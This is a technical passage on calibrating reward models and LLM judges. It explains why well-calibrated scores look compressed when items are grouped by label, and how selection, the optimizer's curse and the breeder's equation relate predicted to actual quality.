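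The general case needs one fact about a calibrated model, which is that the covariance of its scores with the labels equals the variance of its scores. If two calibrated models have the same score variance and a correlation of c with each other, their average has the same covariance with the labels as either model alone, but its variance is smaller by the factor (1 + c) / 2. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

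calibration slope of the average = 2 / (1 + c)

This is 1 only if the two models always agree. It is 1.05 when c = 0.9 and 1.33 when c = 0.5. Satopää and Ungar prove that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too close to the mean. They distinguish combining forecasts to cancel measurement error, which averaging does well, from combining them to add up separate pieces of evidence, which averaging doesn't do. The two models in the table are based on separate evidence.

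Real reward models' scores may be too spread out at first because the models have fitted noise. Averaging the models then also brings the slope closer to 1. If two models each have a slope of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the slope of their average is 0.9 × 2 / 1.8 = 1.

Random forests, which average the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, show the effect on real data. Malhotra and Karanicolas (2020), in *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions*, trained forests on seven standard datasets and found predictions too close to the mean, with the slope of true values against predictions above 1. In a dataset on aircraft wing noise, the true values ran from 104 to 140 decibels and the predictions only from 110 to 132. A straight-line correction, fitted on the training data, reduced the mean squared error on the test data from 14.2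 to 8.5. The correction hardly changed the predictions on two of the seven datasets, where the slope was already close to 1.

Malhotra and Karanicolas trace the bias to the averaging inside each tree, which predicts the mean of the few training points that reach the same final branch. When they grew the trees until each branch held a single point, the bias on the training data disappeared. The proof about averages suggests that averaging across trees matters too. A tree that predicts branch means is exactly calibrated on its training data, so averaging inside branches can narrow its predictions but can't give it a slope above 1. A slope above 1 requires averaging trees that disagree. Trees grown down to single points all return the training label, so averaging them changes nothing. Boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, showed no such bias in their experiments.

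### A pool with less to tell apart

Responses from one strong model may differ less in quality than those in the training data, in which case even a perfect predictor's scores would bunch. Statisticians call this range restriction. The first HelpSteer dataset, in which one model wrote every response, may be an example. Its labels have a standard deviation of 0.98, compared with 1.27 in HelpSteer2. The real difference in spread may be larger, because the first dataset's labels come from single raters and contain more noise. If the single-rater reliability is 0.62 in both datasets, the standard deviation of real quality is 0.77 in the first and 1.16 in HelpSteer2. The first dataset also used business tasks with long documents and only about 200 raters, so the datasets differ in more than the source of their responses.

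On a narrower pool, a reward model's scores can be too spread out even though their standard deviation has fallen. The model with the clue, trained on labels with a standard deviation of 1, gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.71. On a pool whose labels have a standard deviation of 0.5, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.56, so they vary more than the labels. The best multiplier for this pool is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, but the model still uses 0.5, so the slope of labels on scores is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A developer who looked only at the scores might wrongly conclude that they needed stretching.

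The slope stays at 1, however, if the pool differs from the training data only in features the model detects, such as having fewer responses with obvious mistakes. The average label at each score is then the same as before. If the invented model with r = 0.67 had half its usual score spread on such a pool, r would fall to 0.41 and the spread ratio would fall too. The only way to find out which of these has happened is to get ratings from the pool itself.

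### Language models as judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer instructs to grade responses, usually with a written rubric. Nobody has fitted its scores to the labels, so there is no reason to expect them to equal the average label or have a calibration slope of 1. The scores may be too closely bunched, too spread out or too low, and these errors may differ from task to task.

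The clock-drawing audit tested four such judges, including GPT-5, on the same 597 drawings, with about 100 at each grade from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings whose correct grade was 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 whose correct grade was 5. Adding 30 graded examples to the prompt raised the share of 5s it graded correctly from 22% to 52%, but the share of 0s only from 35% to 41%. The team also removed medical language from the prompt to test whether it made the model cautious, and the share of 5s graded correctly fell to 5%.

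Errors at a fixed true grade don't show that a judge is over-compressed, because even a calibrated model scores the best items too low on average. Comparing the judge with a model trained on the same task is more useful. For clock drawings, Zhang and colleagues report that 34.0% of GPT-5's grades erred toward the center, against 25.6% for their best trained model. The slope of GPT-5's grades against the true ones was 0.049 lower than the trained model's, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.096. (That slope predicts scores from labels, the reverse of the calibration slope.) So GPT-5 bunched its grades more, but much of the bunching also appears in a model fitted to the labels.

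*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all overmarked the weakest work and undermarked the strongest. The researchers tried 27 prompts, some of which told the model to avoid squeezing marks into the middle. GPT-5.4's marks were still compressed under its best prompt, which included that instruction. Averaging the three models' marks didn't remove the compression, because they shared the error. As with the clock drawings, a calibrated marker would show some of this compression, especially because human markers don't fully agree with each other. Published correlations between two human markers on comparable work range from 0.47 to 0.93.

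The same judge can also bunch its scores toward the middle on one question but not on another. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) examines Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When Jev rated humor, 59% of its scores fell in the middle fifth of the scale, compared with 20% of the human averages. When it rated relevance, its scores varied more than the human ratings.

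Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that model judges scored lower than humans overall, more than they bunched scores toward the middle. They gave Jev and three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same written criteria for seven sets of human ratings on ordered levels. They questioned Jev in two ways, which made five judges and 35 comparisons with the human average. The judge's average was lower in 31 of them. The largest gaps were on essays by English learners, where human raters put 36.3% of the labels at level 4 or 5 and no judge put more than 4.2% there. If one counted only the 4s and 5s, a lower average like this would look like a reluctance to give top grades.

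Rounding can produce part of such a gap. Nearly half of the essay labels fell exactly halfway between two levels before the study rounded them up. A second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, scored 0.46 of a level below the rounded-up labels, 0.23 below the unrounded averages and level with labels rounded down. The other judges' shortfall is too large for rounding to explain. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several possible reasons, including a reluctance to give top levels and conventions that the human raters followed but the written criteria left out. Their data can't distinguish between these reasons, and neither more reasoning nor larger models removed the pattern.

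In *RewardVerse*, Tang and colleagues compared six existing video reward models with human ratings, and most had narrow or shifted score distributions. Two models' scores gathered near the bottom of the scale, two near the top, and one model's formed several narrow peaks. Only Q-Scorer had a fairly broad distribution. The team converted each model's scores to a scale from 1 to 5 before plotting them as histograms, so the widths of the distributions depend partly on the conversion. Five of the six models had average correlations with human ratings between 0.33 and 0.47, and Q-Scorer's was the highest. If these five were calibrated, their scores would have less than half the spread of the human ratings. The sixth, VideoScore-v1.1, had an average correlation of −0.03, so a calibrated version would give nearly every video the same score.

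The graders that Tang and colleagues built or prompted themselves allow a firmer test, because the paper gives their standard deviations and their correlations with the human ratings. It doesn't give the standard deviation of the human ratings, but ratings between 1 and 5 with a mean of m have a standard deviation of at most √((5 − m)(m − 1)), which they reach if every rating is a 1 or a 5. Multiplying that limit by the correlation r gives the largest standard deviation that a calibrated grader's scores could have.

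| Grader | Score SD | r | Widest calibrated SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, no rubric | 1.500 | 0.490 | 0.86 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, with rubric | 1.158 | 0.593 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rubric, before training | 0.457 | 0.240 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rubric, after training | 1.332 | 0.505 | 0.96 |

If the correlations cover all the videos in each test set together, all four graders' scores vary more than their accuracy justifies, and the excess would be larger with real human ratings because they also include 2s, 3s and 4s. The untrained Qwen model's scores vary at least as much as their accuracy justifies, even though they look collapsed. Training doubled the model's correlation with human ratings but nearly tripled the spread of its scores, which was too much. One part of the training reward grows with the gap between the scores of the better and the worse video in a pair,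 which pushes scores apart whether or not the model has become more accurate.

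## Grouping items by label and grouping them by score give opposite answers

A developer who suspects that a reward model's scores are too narrow will often look up the responses that raters liked best and see what the model gave them. In the invented model with r = 0.67, once the developer has corrected the mean, responses labeled 4 have an average score of about 3.38, so the model seems to undervalue good work. But the responses that the model scores 3.38 also have an average label of 3.38, which is exactly what a score should tell the developer. (Both figures assume a straight-line relation between scores and labels.)

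The four-response example has the same pattern. Response D has a label of 4 and a score of 3, while response A has a label of 1 and a score of 2. If we group the responses by label, the best one scores a point too low and the worst a point too high. If we group them by score, no score is too high or too low on average, because each equals the average label of the responses that got it.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes the same confusion among people who check supermarket sales forecasts. Grouping by outcome is backward-looking because it shows what was forecast for items that sold a certain amount, while grouping by forecast is forward-looking because it shows how much items with a certain forecast will sell. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast fails a check that groups by outcome. Tichy finds that many practitioners still think this grouping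 is more natural, since outcomes are real and forecasts are only guesses.

### Why the best items always seem undervalued

The slope of the line that best predicts scores from labels is the covariance of the two divided by the label variance, which works out as

slope of scores on labels = r × spread ratio

For a calibrated model, the spread ratio is r, so the slope of average score against label is r². This slope is below 1 if the model makes any errors. When r = 0.67, it is 0.45, so a response labeled one point above the mean scores 0.45 points above it on average.

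This happens because part of every label comes from rater noise and from qualities the model can't detect. Many of the responses with the highest labels are ones for which that part happened to be favorable, and the model's scores can't reflect it. Tichy's clearest case is items that sold nothing on a given day. Every sales forecast is above zero, so the forecast for each of those items was too high.

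The average score a calibrated model gives to responses with a particular label also depends on the rest of the pool. Tichy compares a small dealer who sells ten luxury cars in a day with a supermarket that sells ten bottles of orange juice. Both outcomes were ten, but the car forecast was almost certainly too low and the juice forecast too high. Similarly, a calibrated model will score responses labeled 3 slightly below 3 on average in HelpSteer2, where the mean is 2.87, and well below 3 in a pool of mostly poor responses.

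A model can pass the test grouped by label, but only if its spread ratio is 1/r. The invented model's scores would need a standard deviation of 1.27 / 0.67 = 1.90, much wider than the labels themselves. Its calibration slope would then fall to r², or 0.45, so it would fail the test grouped by score as badly as the calibrated model fails the test grouped by label. Its mean squared error would be

label variance × (1 − r²) / r²

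which is the calibrated model's error divided by r². Here the error rises from 0.89 to 1.98. Giving every response the average label would be better than that, with an error of 1.61.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

In symbols, with Y for the label and S for the score, a calibrated model has

E[Y | S = s] = s for every score s that it gives

where E[Y | S = s] is the average label among all items with that score. Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, calls this auto-calibration and contrasts it with strong calibration, in which the prediction for every item equals that item's own true average.

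Gatti's example has three kinds of item, A, B and C, whose true averages are 2, 6 and 10. Half of all items are A, a quarter are B and a quarter are C. A model that predicts 2 for A and 8 for both B and C is auto-calibrated, since B and C together average 8, but its predictions are too high for B and too low for C.

Auto-calibration also constrains only the average label at each score. Responses scored 3 might all have the label 3, or half might have 2 and half 4. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) compares stricter definitions for models that predict a whole distribution of outcomes. The strictest requires outcomes to follow the predicted distribution, which is hard to check in practice unless the outcome has only two values. A regression reward model outputs a single number, so the definition based on the average is the relevant one.

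A reliability diagram plots the average label at each score against the score. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. A curve steeper than the diagonal means the scores are over-compressed, and a shallower one means they are over-spread. Unlike the calibration slope, the diagram can also show nonlinear errors, such as scores that are calibrated everywhere except near the top.

Since few items share exactly the same score, the usual method is to sort scores into bins and plot the average label in each. Gatti points out that the conclusion then depends heavily on the choice of bins. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, avoid this with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the score rises. Their method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, first sorts the items by score and puts each in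 its own group. Whenever one group has a higher average label than the next, it merges the two and gives both the combined average. It stops when the averages no longer fall anywhere. Here it is with five invented responses:

| Score | Label | After one merge | Final curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| 3.0 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

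The label 3 comes before a 2, so the algorithm merges those two responses and gives them their average, 2.5. That is still above the next label, so it merges all three, and their average is 2.33. No other non-decreasing curve has a smaller squared error on these labels. The data determine the bins, so two developers with the same data will draw the same diagram.

The curve also splits the mean squared error into

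miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the variance of the labels. Discrimination is how much better the curve's values predict the labels than the average label does, and miscalibration is how much the error falls when the curve's values replace the original scores. In the example, miscalibration (0.37) minus discrimination (0.91) plus uncertainty (1.04) equals the error of the original scores (0.50).

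With five labels, most of that 0.37 is noise that the curve has fitted. Gneiting and Resin therefore add a band around the diagonal that shows how far the curve of a calibrated model would typically stray with the same number of items. They describe their method for drawing it as crude, because it assumes that a prediction's error has nothing to do with the size of the prediction. Ratings break that assumption near the ends of the scale, where a label can miss the score by much more in one direction than in the other. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates* takes a different route:

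*Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) builds bands that also serve as a statistical test at a chosen confidence level. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) bases a test on the distances between the isotonic curve and the diagonal.

### A web-page scorer with published counts

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used its *FineWeb-Edu classifier* to pick out the educational pages in FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The classifier scores each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. A Llama 3 model labeled 450,000 pages, and the team trained a regression head on a frozen text-embedding model to predict the labels. The design is the same as that of a regression reward model, except that the items are web pages and the rater is a language model.

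The team also published the number of pages with each combination of label and score for 46,867 pages held out from training. They first limited the scores to the range from 0 to 5 and rounded them to whole numbers. The labels have a mean of 1.31 and a standard deviation of 0.86, and the rounded scores have a mean of 1.32 and a standard deviation of 0.75. The correlation is 0.77. The counts are enough to group the pages both ways:

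| Value | Pages with this label | Their average score | Pages with this score | Their average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 0.52 | 3,714 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 26,512 | 1.09 | 28,496 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 10,322 | 1.76 | 11,144 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 3,407 | 2.58 | 3,025 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 807 | 3.22 | 485 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 125 | 3.04 | 3 | 4.33 |

When pages are grouped by label, the scores look badly compressed. Pages labeled 5 have an average score of 3.04, and only one of the 125 scored 5. When pages are grouped by score, the top scores look slightly too high, since pages scored 4 have an average label of 3.65. The slope of scores on labels is 0.67, but the calibration slope, of labels on scores, is about 0.87, which would mean the scores are a little too spread out.

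Rounding explains most of that shortfall from 1. It adds an error spread roughly evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, which has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. If the error is unrelated to the original score and the label, the original scores have a variance of about 0.484 instead of 0.568, while their covariance with the labels stays at about 0.495. Their calibration slope is then 0.495 / 0.484 = 1.02.

This is only an approximation, because most of the scores are close to 1, but it agrees with what happens at the top of the scale. High scores quickly become rarer as they increase, so most of the pages that round to 4 must have had original scores below 4. If the number of pages falls smoothly as the score rises, their average original score was probably between 3.7 and 3.85, not far above their average label. The model and its training labels are public, so anyone who needs a firmer answer can compute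 the original scores.

Pages labeled 5 score 0.18 lower on average than pages labeled 4, a pattern that is visible only when the pages are grouped by label. The gap is about three standard errors, and neither rounding nor ordinary regression to the mean explains it. The scorer may well be calibrated anyway, because a calibrated model can lack the information that separates a 4 from a 5. But no correction that keeps the order of the scores could bring the pages labeled 5 to the top.

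### Systematic bias or regression to the mean

Some researchers treat the pattern that appears when items are grouped by label as a fault in the model. Much of this work concerns brain age, a person's age as predicted from brain scans, which researchers compare with the person's real age as a sign of brain health. The models tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (Lee and Chen, 2024) adds two constraints to training to prevent this. The mean prediction must equal the mean age among people younger than average, and also among people older than average.

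The method was trained on 500 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested on 500 others. An ordinary kernel model, which predicts a person's age from the ages of people with similar scans, overestimated the ages of the youngest quarter by 7.3 years and underestimated those of the oldest quarter by 6.3 years. With the constraints, these errors fell to 1.5 and 0.1 years, but the typical error for an individual (the root mean squared error) rose from 6.13 to 10.80 years.

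Lee and Chen acknowledge this trade-off but say the increase in error is not critical given the improvement at the extremes. However, the corrected model may have had a larger error than guessing the average age for everyone. The slope of the ordinary model's predictions on real ages was 0.33. If that model was calibrated, the ages had a standard deviation of about 7.5 years, which would be the error from guessing the average. The increase is about what the 1/r² rule predicts, since 6.13 / √0.33 is 10.7.

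Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, apply the idea more directly by fitting a linear regression under the condition that the slope of predictions on outcomes is 1. They prove that in ordinary linear regression this slope equals R². The condition again increases the error more when the outcome is less predictable. In a simulation with two predictors and 500 observations, the mean squared error rose from 0.248 to 0.372 with low noise and from 0.994 to 3.011 with high noise. The outcomes in the high-noise case have a variance of 1.5, so the corrected predictions had about twice the error of always guessing the mean.

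They accept this drawback because researchers often use predictions in place of outcomes they can't measure. Suppose a team compares two language models by their average reward-model score. If which language model wrote a response affects its score only through its label, a true difference of 0.4 in average label will appear as a difference of 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 in the invented reward model's average scores. The team would underestimate the improvement by more than half.

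The team could fix this problem by dividing the estimated difference by 0.45 and leaving the individual scores unchanged. The condition is also strong. If one language model writes longer answers and the reward model overrates length, the difference in scores could be too large instead of too small, and no fixed multiplier would correct it.

Lee and Chen support this use with a simulation, but it is a weak test. The corrected estimates of a true effect of 0.5 averaged between 0.26 and 0.66, but their standard deviations ran from 0.6 to 3.3, so any single study could easily get the wrong sign. The uncorrected estimates, between 0.002 and 0.013, are what predictors with no information about the outcome would produce.

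Astronomers have seen the same pattern and disagreed about it. In *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques*, Dobbels, Baes and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to predict the far-infrared emission and dust temperature of 4,333 galaxies. The networks underestimated the highest values and overestimated the lowest, most noticeably for dust temperature, where R² was only 0.46. Dobbels and colleagues call this regression toward the mean and say it "should not be corrected for". They point out that the slope is 1 when true values are regressed on predictions, and below 1 only when predictions are regressed on true values.

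*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) attributes the narrower range of predictions to measurement error in the inputs, and shows that more training data does not remove it. The model learns a flatter relation than the one between the outcome and the exact input. This flatter relation still gives the best predictions if new inputs have the same measurement error as the training inputs. It becomes a fault when the new inputs are more precise.

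The two sides agree on the mathematics but use the word "bias" for different averages. Lee and Chen mean the average error among items with the same true outcome, while Dobbels and colleagues mean the average error among items with the same prediction. A developer deciding whether to keep a new response knows its score but not its label, so the average error at a given score is the one that affects the decision. Removing the bias that Lee and Chen describe would make that decision worse.

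### The forecaster's dilemma

Grouping by label also distorts comparisons between models. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) begins with the public habit of judging forecasters only after a disaster. If forecasters are judged this way, they do best by always predicting disaster. In 2012, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

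Lerch and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated outcomes that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One third of the variance is predictable. A perfect forecaster predicts that part of each outcome, an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast, and a third forecaster always predicts 0.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
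|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Similarly, a reward model that overrates everything can look best if a developer compares models only on the responses that raters labeled 4. Lerch and colleagues find that grouping by forecast avoids this problem, and that the problem fades as outcomes become more predictable. For a calibrated reward model with r = 0.95, the slope of scores on labels would be 0.90, so grouping by label would mislead much less.

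Researchers are having the same argument about AI weather models. An earlier study found that these models underestimate record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the underestimate grows with the margin by which the record is broken. It concluded that the models can't extrapolate beyond their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that even an ideal forecast of the average would show this pattern when the test includes only observed extremes. They argue that it is fairer to test whether a model gives records a reasonable probability. On weather over land in 2022, four AI systems that produce a range of possible outcomes beat the leading physics-based system on heat and cold records at almost every lead time.

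Some people still group items by label even though they know about the problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), for example, reports the error on record-breaking observations alone, while noting that this "is not a proper measure but is commonly reported".

Some shortfalls at the extremes are real. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a physics-based one on the same records. The physics-based model tended to win when the comparison included only extremes that occurred, while the AI models generally won on measures that also count false alarms. The AI models' errors were mostly missed extremes, and the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms.

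The measures that count false alarms are not neutral either, and one of them, a version of squared error that concentrates on values beyond a threshold, penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues also found that the models differed mainly in calibration, and much less in how well they told extreme cases from ordinary ones. So a model that underrates the best items may be working correctly or may have a real fault, and you can tell which only by grouping items by score.

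### Which grouping fits which use

A developer who keeps the highest-scored items wants to know how good those items are, so the average label at each score is the right figure. Someone who has to find every excellent response, or every dangerous one, needs to know how many of them the cut-off misses, which means starting from the label. The average score of the excellent items is still the wrong figure for that purpose. What matters is the share of them that the cut-off catches and how many other items come with them. The FineWeb-Edu counts supply both:

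| Pages kept | Number kept | Average label | Pages labeled 5 among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 4 or more | 488 | 3.66 | 22 of 125 |
| Score of 3 or more | 3,513 | 3.00 | 107 of 125 |
| Score of 2 or more | 14,657 | 2.14 | 125 of 125 |

Hugging Face recommends a cut-off of 3, which gives a set with an average label of 3.00 and suits a team that wants good training data. A team that must keep every page labeled 5 would have to lower the cut-off to 2 and read nearly a third of the collection.

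The scorer is useful for that search even though it almost never gives a 5. Only 0.27% of all the pages are labelled 5, compared with 2.8% of those scored 3 and 4.3% of those scored 4. A safety team can use a calibrated model in the same way to look for rare dangerous responses. The team shouldn't expect those responses to get the lowest possible score, and it should set its cut-off by the share of known dangerous responses that score below it.

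The mix of labels in a test set affects the averages grouped by score but not those grouped by label. Suppose a test set had equal numbers of pages at every label from 0 to 5, and pages with each label scored as they do now. The average scores in the table grouped by label would stay the same, and so would the share of pages labeled 5 that score above any cut-off. But the average label of pages scored 3 would rise from 2.90 to 4.02, and that of pages scored 4 from 3.65 to 4.20. The scorer would look over-compressed on that test set even though the scorer itself had not changed.

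Developers often build balanced test sets like this because ordinary samples contain few extreme labels. Such a set works well for measuring how many excellent or dangerous items a cut-off catches. To check calibration with it, the developer has to weight each item by how common its label is in the pool the model will score.

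## What selection does to predicted and actual quality

When a developer keeps only the highest-scored responses, the average score of those responses can be far too high an estimate of their quality, because selecting for high scores also selects for responses that the reward model happened to overrate.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options are each worth exactly 0. Each estimate is correct on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. But the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who takes it at face value will be disappointed by an average of 0.85. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54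 with ten.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the curse appears whenever the analyst might pick the wrong option. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, so the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's, so its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate does. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the best option's estimate is right on average. The chosen option's estimate is therefore too high on average unless the analyst is certain to choose correctly.

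Expected disappointment is largest when the three options are equally good. If their values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after finding a fault in their simulation.) Disappointment is also smaller when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high. If the errors always agree, the chance is 50% and the chosen estimate is right on average.

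Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest estimate isn't a bad decision. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and equally noisy estimates, that option is still the best bet, but it is a mistake to take its estimate at face value.

### Why calibrated scores avoid the curse

Smith and Winkler's estimates are unbiased in the sense that options with the same true value have estimates that average that value. The equivalent test for a reward model groups items by label and checks whether each group's average score equals its label. A calibrated model passes a different test, which groups items by score and checks whether each group's average label equals its score. Smith and Winkler call this difference a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage that a commenter quotes under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. When analysts choose, they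 know the estimates but not the true values, so they need estimates that are right on average given what they know.

Their remedy is to start with a prior, a belief held before seeing any estimates about how the true values are distributed. The analyst uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the estimates, then chooses the option with the highest expected value. The rule moves noisy estimates toward the mean, as squared-error training did in the earlier example when the model multiplied a noisy clue by 0.5.

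This correction doesn't change the order of the estimates if they are all equally noisy, but it can change which option is chosen if some are noisier than others. An example from the same comments has ten boxes of coins, each marked with a number. One is marked 50, which is exact. The other nine are marked with numbers between 36 and 60, each with a random error of up to 19 in either direction. All nine noisy boxes hold 45 coins, so a player who takes the one marked 60 gets 5 fewer coins than the exact box holds.

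For a reward model, the argument that calibrated scores are safe to select on has three premises:

1. The score is the expected label given what the model can see, which makes it calibrated.
2. The candidates come from the population on which the developer established this.
3. Selection uses only the score.

Suppose all three hold and a developer keeps every response that scores above 3.5. Responses scored 3.6 have an average label of 3.6, and the same is true of every other score above the cut-off, so the average label of the kept set equals its average score. This holds however few responses the developer keeps, and whether or not the errors follow a bell curve. Best-of-n requires the model to be calibrated among responses to the same prompt as well as across the whole pool, because whether a response is selected depends partly on the other responses' scores.

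### Where the premises fail

Many models produce scores that don't equal the expected label. Prompted judges are the clearest case, and their highest scores may be much too high. Regression models whose predictions vary too much are a milder case, where the actual quality of selected outputs falls short of the predicted quality in proportion to the excess spread.

The second premise can fail because the prior is wrong. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the Bayesian proof uses two distributions of true values, the one the analyst assumes and the one that produces the options. If they differ, the guarantee no longer holds. Ben-Haim (2019) raises the same difficulty in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asking of the required probability density functions, "where do you get these pdf's?" Reward-model developers can answer this better than most analysts because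 they can measure the average label at each score from held-out ratings, but those averages apply only to the kind of pool the ratings came from.

In the earlier model with a noisy clue, the right multiplier was 0.2 on the narrower pool instead of 0.5. If the predictor still used 0.5 there, the top 1 percent would score 1.49 above the mean on average, but their labels would average only 0.60 above it.

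Selecting items by something other than the score can make their actual quality higher or lower than predicted. For example, the Llama 3 training samples that Meta kept only on the Llama rater's judgment may well be better than their scores. In Gatti's example, the result is worse than predicted. A calibrated model predicts 8 for two kinds of item whose true averages are 6 and 10. If the items worth 6 are shorter and a developer also keeps only short items, the average is 6 instead of the predicted 8.

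The most serious failure comes from producing candidates by optimizing against the score. Suppose half the long answers in a training pool are thorough and labeled 4, while the other half are padded and labeled 2. A model that can't tell them apart scores them all 3 and is calibrated on that pool. Reinforcement learning then rewards a language model for long answers, and padding is easier to learn than thoroughness. If nine in ten of the new long answers are padded, their average label is 2.2, but the unchanged reward model still scores them 3.

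Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse and its return under repeated optimization. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, typically four rewrites at a time, and keep the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test questions. They also scored candidates on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the winners' measured advantage overstated their real advantage by 5.0 points on average. Shrinking the measured advantage according to the amount of measurement noise cut the error to within 0.6 points.

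That correction assumes new questions in each round. When the loops reused the same 16 questions every round, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The score here is accuracy on a few questions, so its errors are mostly due to chance. A reward model also makes systematic errors, which a larger sample wouldn't remove.

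Hu and Tang also tested a Bayesian rule for accepting rewrites. It did not produce better final instructions than keeping the best rewrite, which fits Gelman's point that the curse mainly affects the estimate.

An independent second estimate avoids the need for a prior. The developer selects with the score, then asks raters to label a random sample of what was selected, and does not use those labels to select again. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. When no second estimate is available, *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) provides corrected estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid for an option chosen because it looked best.

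### How much selection gains

Suppose scores and labels both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the correlation r between them is 0.6, and the labels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Calibrated scores then have a standard deviation of 0.6. A developer who thinks this is too narrow could stretch them to a standard deviation of 1 to match the labels.

Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the selected items' average score is above the average for all items. If scores are normally distributed, it depends only on the share of items kept.

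| Share kept | Selection intensity | Average score, calibrated | Average score, stretched | Average label, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Top 10 percent | 1.75 | 1.05 | 1.75 | 1.05 |
| Top 1 percent | 2.67 | 1.60 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 3.37 | 2.02 | 3.37 | 2.02 |

Stretching the scores doesn't change their order, so the developer keeps the same items, with the same average label. When the scores are calibrated, the top 1 percent of items have an average score of 1.60 and an average label of 1.60. Stretching raises their average score to 2.67, which would be right only if the model predicted every label perfectly. Compressing the scores to a standard deviation of 0.4 would cause the opposite error, with an average score of 1.07 for the same items.

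Animal and plant breeders have long used the same arithmetic. If they breed only from the animals with the highest measured yield, the offspring are better than average, but by less than their parents were. The breeder's equation is

R = h² × S

where S is how far the selected parents exceed the average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that passes to offspring. If the parents gave 10 liters more milk than average and the heritability were 0.3, the daughters would give 3 liters more. For a reward model, S is the selected items' advantage in score, R is their advantage in label, and the calibration slope takes the place of heritability. The slope is 0.6 for the stretched scores, and 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.60.

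The advantage in score is the selection intensity times the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. The slope is r × label SD / score SD. Multiplying the two cancels the score SD:

average gain in label = selection intensity × r × label SD

The spread of the scores has no effect on how much selection raises actual quality. Only a higher r, a more varied pool or stricter selection can increase that gain.

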